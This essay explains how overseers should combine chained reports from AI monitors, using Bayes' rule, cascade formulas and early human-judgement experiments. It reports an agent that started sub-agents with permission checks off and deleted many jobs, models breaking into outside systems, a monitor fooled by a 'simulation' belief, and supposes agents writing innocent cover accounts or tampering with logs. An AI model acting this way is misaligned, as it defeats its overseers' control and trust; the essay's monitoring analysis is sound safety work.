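# How people combine chained reports from unreliable AI monitors

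## A person at the end of a chain of AI monitors

AI monitoring is the use of one AI model to watch the work of another. Most of the effort now goes into agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. A large developer's agents produce far more logs of their actions than its staff can read, so other models read the logs first, and the overseer (the person who must decide what to do) often sees only the last of several reports. If each stage's error rates are known, probability theory can show how much weight that last report deserves. Experiments are needed to find out whether people give it that weight, and psychologists have studied versions of this question since the 1970s.

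We can base an example on a real incident. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) is a security blog's commentary on a risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. By the blog's account, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because no monitor covered the agents.

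Suppose monitors had covered them. (From here on, the example is invented.) The log has several hundred steps. A first model, the monitor, reads it and flags the step with the delete command, with a line or two of explanation. A second model, the reviewer, reads the flag and explanation and either upholds the flag or drops it. A third model summarizes whatever the reviewer upheld in perhaps four sentences. The overseer reads the summary and has to choose between stopping the agent, calling whoever runs the cluster, and closing the case.

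The conclusion that the monitor or the reviewer reaches about a case, such as "flagged" or "cleared", is its verdict. An intermediate summary is a shortened account that one stage passes to the next in place of what it read. (With a very long log there may be summaries of summaries, or hierarchical summarization.)

Even the log is only a report of the event. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its user sees a plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. In one session the agent was filling a shopping cart with pizza and side dishes. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

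### Why the pipelines exist

People are placed at the end of a chain of AI monitors because there are too many transcripts for them to read. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four security incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for more, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. If a person had done the second stage instead, at five minutes per transcript, it would have taken about 380 working years. Five minutes is also little time to review a long run, and the runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

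That search was a one-time look back. The best available description of routine monitoring is also second-hand. The site ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic runs two monitors over its internal traffic after the fact. One reads all the reasoning-heavy output from the common agent programs, but not the prompts. The other sees both prompt and output, and reads 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of the rest. A second stage filters out false positives, and about 50 agent runs a week reach human researchers.

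People come last in the chain because their attention is scarce, and it can run short even there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from a related task, checking the environments in which Anthropic trains its models. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, and a person had to judge each flag. By spring 2026, faults were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases human reviewers also dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

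Giving the overseer the whole log whenever a flag gets through is sometimes right, but it helps less than one might expect. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the twelve participants had the full record and found it verbose and hard to come back to. On a question about the price of annual aquarium passes, person and agent together got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts. Summaries are less verbose, but a summary of the general process can hide an error in a single step, such as the deletion of jobs in our overseer's case.

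### Chains and panels

In the running example, each stage after the monitor reads the previous stage's report instead of the log, which makes the arrangement a chain. If the reviewer read the log and judged it from scratch, the monitor and reviewer would form a panel, an arrangement in which several monitors each read the original record.

Reviewers in a chain and reviewers on a panel differ in which errors they can correct. A reviewer in a chain can notice that the monitor's explanation makes no sense, or that the deletion as described would break no rule. It cannot notice that the monitor misread which jobs the agent owned, because the evidence on ownership is in the log, which a reviewer on a panel sees but a reviewer in a chain does not.

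Neither arrangement depends on the order in which reports arrive. Suppose the overseer receives the monitor's flag at noon and the reviewer's agreement at one o'clock. The agreement is a second reading of the evidence if the reviewer read the log, but a comment on the first reading if it read only the flag. The message could have the same wording in both cases, so the overseer can't tell them apart without being told what the reviewer read.

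Real systems often combine chained reports with direct review. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts themselves, so the second stage was not a link in a chain in the sense used here. But Claude received only the transcripts that the first scan had flagged, so it could not catch anything that scan missed. The account of the weekly pipeline by ai.rud.is doesn't make clear whether the filtering stage rereads the agent's run or works from the first monitor's output, which matters a good deal for the value of the final report.

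*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system for auditing shopping chatbots, with a longer chain that includes people in the middle. A human auditor tries to provoke a chatbot into a harmful answer. One AI agent flags possible failures in the conversation, and the auditor decides which are real. A second agent drafts a report, which the auditor can edit. A third combines the reports from many sessions into a dashboard for a practitioner at the company. The auditor has seen the conversation and can use it to overrule a flag, but a practitioner who reads only the dashboard is at the end of a chain of reports.

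An auditor protects the practitioner only to the extent that the auditor exercises judgment. Park and colleagues found that many of the 71 auditors in the study often accepted the agent's flags and drafts with little change. A stage that has access to the record but doesn't use it relies only on the previous stage's report, even if a diagram of the system shows it connected to the record.

Monitors on a panel may also make the same errors. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught the three incidents it had analysed in depth (it found the fourth later). Anthropic reports that they would have missed one. The agent, a model named Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly described its environment as a simulation, and the monitor concluded from this reasoning that no real harm was occurring. Three such monitors reading the same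 reasoning might well have failed together. A link between the errors of two reports is called dependence, and it means that the second report adds less than it would alone.

### What one flag is worth

Before any chain comes the single report. Take the monitor in the running example and give it some illustrative figures.

The monitor reads logs, 1% of which contain a harmful action. This is the base rate, the chance that a log is harmful before anyone has read a report on it. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful logs, which is its hit rate, and 5% of the harmless ones, which is its false-alarm rate. Together, the hit rate and false-alarm rate describe its reliability, or how closely its reports match the truth. For 10,000 logs, the counts are as follows.

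| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All logs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

An overseer who knows only that a log was flagged knows that it is one of the 585 logs in the first column. Of these, 90 are harmful, so the chance of harm is 15.4%. This is the posterior, the probability that a case is harmful given the reports.

The same sum is easier to extend in terms of odds. The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so a base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a report is its probability if the case is harmful, divided by its probability if the case is harmless. For a flag from this monitor that is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Bayes' rule then says that the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio:

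$$\frac{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{no harm}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{no harm})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{harm})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{no harm})}=\frac{1}{99}\times 18=\frac{18}{99}$$

Odds of 18 to 99 are a probability of 18/117, which is 15.4% again.

The formula separates the likelihood ratio, which depends on the monitor, from the prior odds, which depend on the workload. A flag doesn't show either one. The likelihood ratio also depends on the mix of cases, since a hit rate measured on clumsy sabotage may not hold for subtle sabotage. An identically worded flag from the same monitor means a 67% chance of harm when the base rate is 10%, and a 1.8% chance when it is 0.1%.

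Here, reducing false alarms raises the posterior probability much more than improving the hit rate does. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% lifts the posterior only from 15.4% to 16.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% lifts it to 47.6%. This is why some systems add a second stage specifically to remove false positives.

For serious harm a base rate of 1% is probably generous. The four incidents in Anthropic's search comprised seven runs. If each run counts as one transcript, that is seven in 481 million. The first scan flagged about 1.9% of everything and caught all seven, so on the known cases its flag had a likelihood ratio of about 52, nearly three times that of the invented monitor. A flagged transcript still had less than one chance in a million of being one of the seven. (The scan was looking for internet access and not for harm as such, and milder trouble was surely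 more common, so this is an extreme case.)

A verdict of "cleared" is evidence too. Its likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, about 0.105, which lowers the chance of harm from 1% to roughly 0.1%. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence if the monitor reads only 0.2% of the logs. A harmful log then produces no flag 99.82% of the time and a harmless one 99.99% of the time, so seeing no flag lowers the overseer's estimate only from 1% to 0.998%. If no flag is possible, its absence is not evidence at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, for almost a year a setting that turned off Anthropic's safety classifiers for outside contractors also turned off the record of the classifiers' flags, so those chats could not have produced a flag whatever they contained.

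In the deleted-jobs example, the overseer has a flag and should put the chance of harm at about 15%. Experiments have long shown that people make two errors with numbers like these. Conservatism is changing one's belief less than the evidence warrants, as when the overseer starts at 1%, reads the flag and goes up only to 4%. Base-rate neglect is giving the base rate too little weight, as when the overseer hears that the monitor catches 90% of harmful logs and concludes that this log is 90% likely to be harmful.

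The errors here push in opposite directions, so some people could trust the monitors too much and others too little, and the same person could do either on different days. Dismissing flags is also somewhat understandable. With the figures above, a reviewer who dismissed every flag as a false alarm would be right 85% of the time, but would miss every harmful case the monitor had caught.

### Where the evidence comes from

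No published experiment appears to have put people at the end of a chain of AI monitors and varied the number of stages. The mathematics of cascaded inference (reasoning from a report to an event, and from the event to a conclusion, through one or more uncertain steps) applies to any source, human or machine. Experiments on how people reason this way began in the 1970s. Some gave participants the reliability of each source as a number, some withheld it, and others supplied several reports that agreed, conflicted or shared an origin. These experiments are primary evidence about human judgement, but they did not involve AI agents.

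Work on AI systems is mostly from 2025 and 2026. It includes measurements of what monitors catch and what summaries lose, studies of people who make decisions using an AI system's report, and trials of aids meant to help them. Most of it comes from settings that resemble AI monitoring, sometimes only loosely, rather than from AI monitoring itself. In each study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people checked ordinary web tasks. Park and colleagues followed audit reports to the people who receive them, but they studied only four recipients, using interviews and think-aloud sessions. Besides a summary of the failures, the four wanted to know what the audit had covered, how each finding came about, and whether anyone could reproduce it.

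## What probability theory says a chain of reports is worth

A summary that reaches the overseer is evidence about a verdict, and the verdict is evidence about the log. Bayes' rule works as it does for a single flag, provided the overseer uses the likelihood ratio of the report they received. A report that a monitor flagged a log is usually weaker evidence than the flag itself.

Courts have the same problem with witnesses. In an example from Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene of a crime. The jury has to judge whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there points to guilt. Schum and Martin blame much of the trouble in earlier studies of witness credibility on a failure to separate the testimony from the event. To keep these separate, H will stand for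 the hypothesis (the log is harmful, or the defendant is guilty), D for the event that bears on it, and R for the report of that event.

### The formula for one report of one event

The likelihood ratio of R depends on four probabilities. The reporter's hit rate h is the chance of R if D happened, and its false-alarm rate f is the chance of R if D did not happen. The chance of D is p₁ if H is true and p₂ if H is false.

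Suppose H is true. The report can then come about in two ways. Either D happened and the reporter reported it, which has probability p₁h, or D did not happen and the reporter reported it anyway, which has probability (1 − p₁)f. These add up to f + p₁(h − f). If H is false, the same sum holds with p₂ in place of p₁. Dividing one by the other gives the cascaded likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(R\mid H)}{P(R\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{f+p_1(h-f)}{f+p_2(h-f)}$$

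A perfect reporter has h = 1 and f = 0, so the formula reduces to p₁/p₂, the evidential value of the event itself. If a reporter is equally likely to report D whether or not it happened, then h = f, the ratio is 1, and the report provides no evidence.

The derivation assumes that h and f are the same whether H is true or false, which means that R depends on H only through D. This always holds when a reviewer receives only the monitor's verdict, because the reviewer has no other information about the log.

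Multiplying h and f by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. An alarm from a reviewer that returns "harmful" after 90% of flags and 10% of clearances is therefore worth the same as an alarm from one that does so after 9% and 1%. But the second reviewer raises a tenth as many alarms and misses nearly all harmful cases. Schum and Martin similarly observed that testimony from a poor observer who is reluctant to give it can be worth as much as testimony from a sharp observer who is eager to give it.

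### Adding a reviewer to the example

Take the monitor from the running example again, with its hit rate of 90%, its false-alarm rate of 5% and a base rate of 1%. Now add a reviewer that receives the monitor's verdict on every log, flagged or cleared, and nothing else. After a flag it returns "harmful" 90% of the time. After a clearance it returns "harmful" 10% of the time, perhaps because it garbles the verdict or describes a flag that the monitor never raised. (The law of hearsay has the same worry, that the person who relays a statement may have invented it.)

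The event D is now the monitor's flag, so p₁ = 0.90, p₂ = 0.05, h = 0.90 and f = 0.10. The likelihood ratio of the reviewer's "harmful" is

$$\frac{0.10+0.90\times 0.80}{0.10+0.05\times 0.80}=\frac{0.82}{0.14}\approx 5.9$$

An overseer who sees only the reviewer's "harmful" should put the chance of harm at 5.6%, about a third of what the flag alone would justify. For 10,000 logs, the reviewer's "harmful" verdicts break down as follows. (These are expected counts, hence the halves.)

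| | "Harmful" after a flag | "Harmful" after a clearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful logs | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Harmless logs | 445.5 | 940.5 | 1,386 |
| All logs | 526.5 | 941.5 | 1,468 |

Almost two thirds of the reviewer's "harmful" verdicts are about logs that the monitor had cleared. The monitor cleared 9,415 logs and flagged only 585, so even a 10% error rate on the cleared logs produces more "harmful" verdicts than the flagged logs do.

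If the overseer sees both the monitor's flag and the reviewer's verdict, the right answer is 15.4%, the same as with the flag alone. The reviewer's only information about the log is the flag, so its verdict adds no evidence, and the overseer should stay at 15.4% even if the reviewer returned "harmless". Forwarding the monitor's verdict along with the reviewer's would therefore recover all the information that the extra stage lost.

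If the second monitor had read the log itself, the two would form a panel. If it also had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, each flag would have a likelihood ratio of 18, the two flags together would have a ratio of 18 × 18 = 324, and the posterior would be 76.6%. So "two systems consider this log harmful" could justify a 15.4% or a 76.6% belief that the log is harmful, depending on what the second system read.

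Many pipelines send the reviewer only the flagged logs, so it cannot raise an alarm about a cleared one. This makes f = 0, and the formula gives p₁/p₂, or 18. The probability that a log is harmful is therefore 15.4% after an upheld flag, exactly what it was after the original flag. The reviewer also drops one flag in ten at random, which cuts the number of harmful logs that reach the overseer from 90 to 81. A reviewer needs information beyond the monitor's verdict to be useful as a filter for false positives.

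Adding more reviewers of the same kind has a limited effect. Suppose two reviewers each receive every verdict, make their errors independently, and both return "harmful". An overseer who multiplied their likelihood ratios would get about 34 and a posterior of 25.7%. But both are reporting the same flag, and the correct calculation goes through that flag:

$$\frac{0.90\times0.90^2+0.10\times0.10^2}{0.05\times0.90^2+0.95\times0.10^2}=\frac{0.730}{0.050}=14.6$$

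The posterior is 12.9%, about half of what multiplication gives. A third such reviewer would raise it to 15.1%, but adding more could never raise it above 15.4%, because they can only convince the overseer that the monitor raised a flag. Schum and Martin call this corroborative redundancy. A second witness to the same event adds nothing when the first is perfectly credible.

### Why the weakest link sets a ceiling

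The reviewer's "harmful" had a likelihood ratio of 5.9, lower than both the monitor's ratio p₁/p₂, which is 18, and the reviewer's own ratio h/f, which is 9. Whenever p₁ is greater than p₂ and h is greater than f, the cascaded likelihood ratio cannot exceed either of these ratios.

The result can't exceed p₁/p₂ because the formula is p₁(h − f)/p₂(h − f), which equals p₁/p₂, with f added to the top and bottom, and adding the same positive amount to both parts of a ratio above 1 brings it closer to 1. It can't exceed h/f either, because the top and bottom are both mixtures of h and f, so the top is at most h and the bottom is at least f. The same argument applies at each further stage, so a chain of any length is worth no more than its weakest link. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, reached the same conclusion for military intelligence, where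 an analyst may be nearly sure of an indicator that has little to do with what the enemy will do next.

Schum and Martin found that a weak link does the same harm at any position in the chain, provided that each event depends only on the event one step closer to the hypothesis. This is exactly true when each link's two error rates are equal, but not for all links. In our example, swapping the monitor's and reviewer's rates changes the ratio only from 5.9 to 6.0.

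The position of a rare event matters more. The formula uses p₁ and p₂ separately, not just their ratio, so two events with the same ratio can be worth very different amounts once somebody has to report them. An event with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 and another with 0.04 and 0.01 both have a likelihood ratio of 4 when seen directly. Reported by a source with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the common event is worth 2.3, but the rare one is worth only 1.2 because most reports of it are false alarms. Schum and Martin add that a rare event lowers a chain's value most when it is next to the hypothesis. If the two events form one chain and the last is observed perfectly, the chain is worth 1.7 when the rare event is last and 1.1 when it is next to the hypothesis.

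This is a problem for AI monitoring because most events worth reporting are rare. A misaligned agent may be a hundred times more likely than an aligned one to copy its own weights to an outside server, but a summary that mentions such copying could still be weak evidence if summaries sometimes mention copying that never happened.

### Longer chains

With three or more stages the formula becomes tedious to write out, and it is easier to give each stage a matrix. Each row stands for what the stage receives, each column for what it reports, and each entry is the probability of that report given that input. Multiplying the matrices in order gives the error rates of the whole chain. With the monitor's matrix first and the reviewer's second,

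$$\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.10\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.10\\0.10&0.90\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.82&0.18\\0.14&0.86\end{pmatrix}$$

The left-hand column of the result holds the 0.82 and 0.14 from before. The right-hand column gives the likelihood ratio for the reviewer's "harmless", which is 0.18/0.86, or about 0.21. Clearances therefore also become weaker evidence when the reviewer relays them. The reviewer's "harmless" should lower the overseer's probability of harm from 1% to 0.2%, while the monitor's own clearance would have justified 0.1%.

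In general, a chain with matrices M₁ to Mₙ has the overall matrix

$$M=M_1M_2\cdots M_n$$

and the likelihood ratio of a final report is its entry in the "harmful" row divided by its entry in the "harmless" row. Johnson and Halpin wrote the model in this form for the US Army. In their scenario an analyst receives a message about an enemy unit, relates it to the posture of the unit's striking force, relates the posture to a set of indicators, and relates the indicators to the three things the enemy might do: attack, defend or withdraw. Each step is a matrix, and after the multiplication the analyst weights the result by the prior probabilities and rescales it to add up to one. The matrices need not be square, so a monitor could have three verdicts ("flagged", "unclear" and "cleared") without any change to the method.

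Johnson and Halpin also argued that each stage should pass on how strongly the data favour one state over another, and that the prior probabilities of the final hypotheses should be applied only once, at the end. A monitor that reports "15% likely to be harmful" has already used the base rate. An overseer who treats this figure as fresh evidence and combines it with the base rate again will count the rarity of harm twice.

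The posterior falls as the monitor's verdict passes through more stages with the reviewer's error rates, as shown below. Each stage receives only the previous verdict, and every verdict, including a clearance, goes on to the next stage.

| Length of chain | "Harmful" if the log is harmful | "Harmful" if it is harmless | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 90% | 5% | 18 | 15.4% |
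| 2 stages | 82% | 14% | 5.9 | 5.6% |
| 3 stages | 75.6% | 21.2% | 3.6 | 3.5% |
| 4 stages | 70.5% | 27.0% | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 10 stages | 55.4% | 44.0% | 1.3 | 1.3% |

The gap between the two percentages starts at 85 points and shrinks by a fifth with every stage, to 68, then 54.4, and so on. This is because a stage with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate performs the same as one that copies its input 80% of the time and reports the result of a coin toss the other 20%. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) gives the same rule for causal chains. The effect at the far end is the product of the effects of the links, so each link weakens the effect of all the others, whether they come earlier or later in the chain.

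A theorem in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), a paper on clinical prediction, extends this to reports of any kind, including free text. It relies on the Dobrushin coefficient of a reporting stage, which is the greatest difference that a change of input can make to the probabilities of the stage's outputs. For a stage with two inputs and two outputs, the coefficient is h − f, or 0.8 for our reviewer. The difference between the output probabilities for harmful and harmless cases after a stage is at most the coefficient times the difference before it. As a result, a person's success rates on harmful and harmless cases average at most 92.5% if they see our monitor's verdict, 84% if they see only the reviewer's, and 77.2% after a third stage, however they interpret the report.

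The steady shrinkage depends on every stage having the same error rates. A summarizer that always copies the verdict correctly has a coefficient of 1 and loses no information, so adding stages does harm only when those stages sometimes get the previous verdict wrong.

### Why strong evidence loses the most

Suppose a source with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1 reports two events. The first has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 under the two hypotheses, for a likelihood ratio of 99. The second has probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, for a ratio of 3. Learning of the events through this source reduces the first ratio to 8.3, but the second only to 2.3.

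The difference comes from the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The first event is strong evidence because it happens only 1% of the time when H is false. But the source reports it 10.8% of the time when H is false, and nearly all of those reports are false alarms, so the denominator becomes about eleven times as large. For the weaker event, the denominator rises only from 0.25 to 0.30, because the event was already fairly likely when H was false and the false reports add little. If an event could never happen when H is false, seeing it directly would be conclusive, but a report of it from this source would still have a likelihood ratio of at most h/f, which is 9.

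The same thing happens with DNA evidence. If two unrelated people have a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing a profile, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match one time in a thousand, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of about a thousand, not a billion.

This point isn't obvious to people. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, recounts that researchers in earlier experiments concluded this after watching participants overrate strong evidence from unreliable sources. The point conflicts with a natural shortcut, which is to work out what the event would be worth if it were certain and then reduce that by a fixed proportion for the source.

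Improving the monitor in a pipeline can therefore make little difference. If the monitor in our chain were perfect, flagging every harmful log and no harmless ones, an overseer who sees only the reviewer's "harmful" should still put the probability that the log is harmful at just 8.3%, up from 5.6%. Keeping the old monitor and cutting the reviewer's false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise that probability to 13.1%.

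### When the reviewer has other information

Everything so far has relied on the assumption that a report depends on H only through D. Without it, the reporter has one pair of rates when H is true (h₁ and f₁) and another when H is false (h₂ and f₂), and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{f_1+p_1(h_1-f_1)}{f_2+p_2(h_2-f_2)}$$

The weakest-link ceiling does not apply when the reviewer rereads the log, so an upheld flag can be stronger evidence than the monitor's flag alone. Suppose the reviewer gets only flagged logs but rereads each one, and upholds 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones. An upheld flag then has a likelihood ratio of 85.5, compared with 18 for the monitor's flag alone, and the posterior is 46.3%. The monitor's written explanation can have a similar but smaller effect. If correct flags tend to come with more coherent explanations, a reviewer that reads the explanation learns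 more about the log than it would from the verdict alone.

The monitor's explanation can also mislead the reviewer in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose an agent that does something harmful also writes a convincing innocent account of it, and the monitor's explanation quotes that account. The reviewer still upholds 90% of the false flags, but now upholds only 10% of the correct ones. When the monitor clears a log, the reviewer still returns "harmful" 10% of the time. Out of 10,000 logs, the reviewer returns "harmful" for 10 harmful ones and 1,386 harmless ones. The chance of harm after a "harmful" verdict is therefore 0.7%, which is below the 1% base rate.

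Each link in this chain appears to work well when tested on ordinary traffic. A flag favours harm by 18 to 1, and the reviewer returns "harmful" after 78% of flags and only 10% of clearances. Schum and Martin call this a failure of transitivity: A favours B and B favours C, but A does not favour C. They show that it can't happen if each event depends only on its neighbour in the chain, but often can otherwise. Detecting it requires separate reviewer error rates for harmful and harmless logs, rather than an average. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* gives the same warning about patients whose reporting depends directly on whether they are ill. Such bias can create an apparent difference between the classes or destroy a real one, and a single noise parameter can't capture it.

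The reporter's behaviour may itself be evidence. Testimony against a witness's own preference is stronger evidence than the same testimony from a neutral witness, and Schum and Martin give equations for how much stronger. They also found that silence, or a failure to produce a record, can be at least as informative as an explicit answer. An overseer might likewise treat a log that stops shortly before the deletions as evidence against the agent, if agents that do harm are more likely than others to interfere with their logs.

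### Where the theory came from

Schum and Martin credit the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore with first pointing out that most reasoning from evidence has several stages, which he called "catenated" inference. Wigmore drew complicated diagrams of the evidence in legal cases, but he regretted that logicians had no rules for weighing a whole mass of mixed evidence. Schum and Martin cite a 1937 edition of his work.

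It took another few decades to work out the rules. David Schum and Wesley DuCharme published a paper in 1971 on how the impact of evidence relates to its reliability, and Johnson cites it for the step of splitting a report's probability according to whether the event occurred. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, extended the analysis to any number of unreliable sources that report on the same event, whether they agree or conflict. They left out cases in which the sources' reporting behaviour is itself evidence. Their paper appeared in a special issue of *Organizational Behavior and Human Performance*, along with a more general model by Scott Barclay and Clinton Kelly. Schum (1973), in *Concluding Comments About the Special Issue on Hierarchical Inference*, wrote that these papers showed how complex the dependence between events can be and how carefully one has to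 state which events are independent.

The Army's interest was practical. Johnson and Halpin wrote that the Army was collecting far more battlefield information than before, which put more demands on its analysts. They proposed that people judge each item and a computer combine the judgements. They and others also ran experiments to see how people manage without such help. Johnson and Halpin treated source reliability as one more stage between the event and the report. By 1982 Anne Martin had written an algorithm for structures of almost any complexity, with any pattern of dependence, and a computer program that used it.

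The mathematics reached AI research the same year, in Pearl's (1982) *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*. Pearl complained that most AI systems passed beliefs around by improvised rules because their designers thought exact probability was impractical. He showed that a tree of hypotheses can be updated exactly if each node exchanges messages with its neighbours through matrices like those above, and he cited Schum and Martin's work as one application. He also had to prevent a feedback loop. If a node's belief strengthens its neighbour's, which then strengthens the first node's, the same evidence is counted again on every pass. Pearl therefore kept the support from above a node separate from the support from below. When a node receives a message from the node above it, it first divides out its own last contribution to that message. Two AI monitors that discuss a case and grow more confident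 with each exchange may be in the same loop without this correction.

In *Distributed detection by a large team of sensors in tandem*, Papastavrou and Athans (1992) studied a related arrangement in which each sensor in a line makes its own observation before passing on a yes-or-no message. They found that the error at the end of the line can approach zero as the line grows, but only if there is no upper limit on how strong a single sensor's observation can be. If the later stages of a chain observe nothing new, making the chain longer cannot reduce the error and may increase it.

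### What real pipelines don't supply

The mathematics applies to AI monitors as it does to witnesses, but only once somebody has supplied the probabilities. Johnson and Halpin acknowledged that splitting a judgement into stages makes each judgement easier but requires somebody to first estimate the probabilities that connect the stages. They knew of no formal procedure even for choosing the stages.

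The hit rate on real harm is probably the hardest number to get in AI monitoring. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts caught all seven runs from the four known incidents, but the true hit rate could still be well below 100%. A scan that caught only 65% of such runs would catch all seven about one time in twenty. The seven were also runs that people already knew about, so they may have been easier to catch than the ones nobody has found. Developers can plant harmful runs to get a larger sample, but the hit rate on planted runs applies to real ones only if the two are alike.

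A reviewer's rates are no easier to estimate. The formula requires separate rates for the reviewer after a flag and after a clearance. Testing the reviewer on original logs gives different rates, because in the chain it reads a verdict or a short explanation instead. The published figures for Anthropic's weekly pipeline can't fill in either matrix, since they cover only how much the monitors read and how many runs reach people. We also can't choose the right formula without knowing whether the filtering stage rereads the run.

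A chain of three stages with two possible verdicts each requires estimating six rates if every stage depends only on the verdict before it, and 14 if each stage may also depend on the log and on all earlier verdicts. With five stages, the numbers are 10 and 62. In the case with more dependence, half of the rates are for harmful logs, and there are few of those to estimate them from.

Engineers have a partial solution to a version of this problem in sensor networks. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) considers sensors that each send one bit over a noisy link to a central computer. The ideal way to combine the bits depends on information the computer may not have, including the error probability of every link. A simpler rule, which counts the sensors reporting a target, remains usable as long as each sensor is at least as likely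 to report a target when one is present as when none is. An overseer could likewise count the flags from a panel, but this doesn't work for a chain, because all of its reports go back to a single reading of the log.

The missing rates can greatly change what the overseer should believe. With our monitor and a reviewer that upholds 90% of flags, a log whose final report is "harmful" has a 5.6% chance of being harmful if the reviewer's false-alarm rate is 10%, 13.1% if it is 1%, and 15.4% if the reviewer never sees a cleared log. If the reviewer rereads the log, the chance could be several times higher. An overseer who doesn't know which case applies has to average over them, unless the report includes the monitor's own flag.

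## Experiments with chained reports of stated reliability

In the running example, an overseer who sees only the reviewer's report of "harmful" should put the chance of harm at 5.6%. In the early 1970s, psychologists tested people on a simpler version of this problem, in which a source of known reliability reports one event and the person judges what the report implies. Most people trusted a poor source less than a good one, but still far too much.

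### Two urns and an informant who lies

Johnson documented one of these experiments in detail for the US Army. The participants were 22 enlisted men who had just finished training as image interpreters. One gave odds below 1 to 1, which the answer format did not allow, so the analysis covers the other 21.

Each problem showed two urns, each holding 100 red and blue balls. One urn had 95, 90, 85 or 75 red balls, and the other had the same number of blue balls. The men had to imagine that the experimenter chose an urn by tossing a coin, drew a ball without looking, and showed it to an informant who reported its colour. Johnson called the informants "agents", but they were imaginary people. An informant with a reliability of 60% told the truth 60% of the time and named the other colour otherwise. The informants didn't know which urn the ball came from, so their lies could not depend on it. The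 men circled the likelier urn and wrote down the odds in its favour.

Suppose a 60% reliable informant reports a red ball, and the urns are the 95–5 pair. If the ball came from the mostly red urn, the informant reports red with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.59. If it came from the mostly blue urn, the probability is 0.41. The report justifies odds of 0.59/0.41, or 1.44 to 1, which is a 59% chance that the urn is mostly red. The informant's hit rate of 0.6 and false-alarm rate of 0.4 set a weakest-link ceiling of 1.5 to 1 on these odds, however lopsided the urns.

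Johnson discusses three shortcuts that people might take instead:

- Treat the report as certain. A red ball from these urns is worth 19 to 1, so the answer is 19 to 1.
- Follow the best guess. The ball was probably red, so work out what a red ball would mean, and then shade the answer down a little because the informant might be lying.
- Multiply the odds by the reliability. This gives 19 × 0.6, or 11.4 to 1, which is a 92% chance.

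The third shortcut goes wrong because an informant who is right 60% of the time is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. If the informant were right 50% of the time, the correct odds would be 1 to 1, but multiplying would still give 9.5 to 1.

### What the men answered

The main part of the experiment had 60 problems. In each, the informant reported how many balls of each colour came up in five draws, lying or telling the truth about each ball separately. The problems covered every combination of the four pairs of urns, five reliabilities (60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%) and three possible reports (a 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0 split between the colours).

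The men chose the right urn in all but one of 1,320 choices. The man who chose wrongly wrote that the informant was lying. The informant had reported three red balls and two blue, an unlikely draw from a 95–5 urn, and was only 70% reliable, so the chance of at least one lie was about 99%. But a lie was equally likely whichever urn the balls came from, and the mostly red urn was still the better choice.

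The odds were much less accurate. With a fully reliable informant, they were generally too low, and they fell further short as the evidence got stronger. Other experiments of the time found the same pattern, called conservatism. The men's odds for a 5–0 split did not differ significantly from their odds for a 4–1 split, although with the 95–5 urns and a fully reliable informant, the correct odds are about 2.5 million to 1 and 6,859 to 1, respectively.

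The men gave lower odds as reliability fell, and their odds at each of the five levels differed significantly from those at every other level. This suggests that, as a group, they were not treating reports as certain. But the correct odds fell much faster, and by the 60% level the men's odds were generally too high, most clearly for 3–2 splits, where the evidence was weakest.

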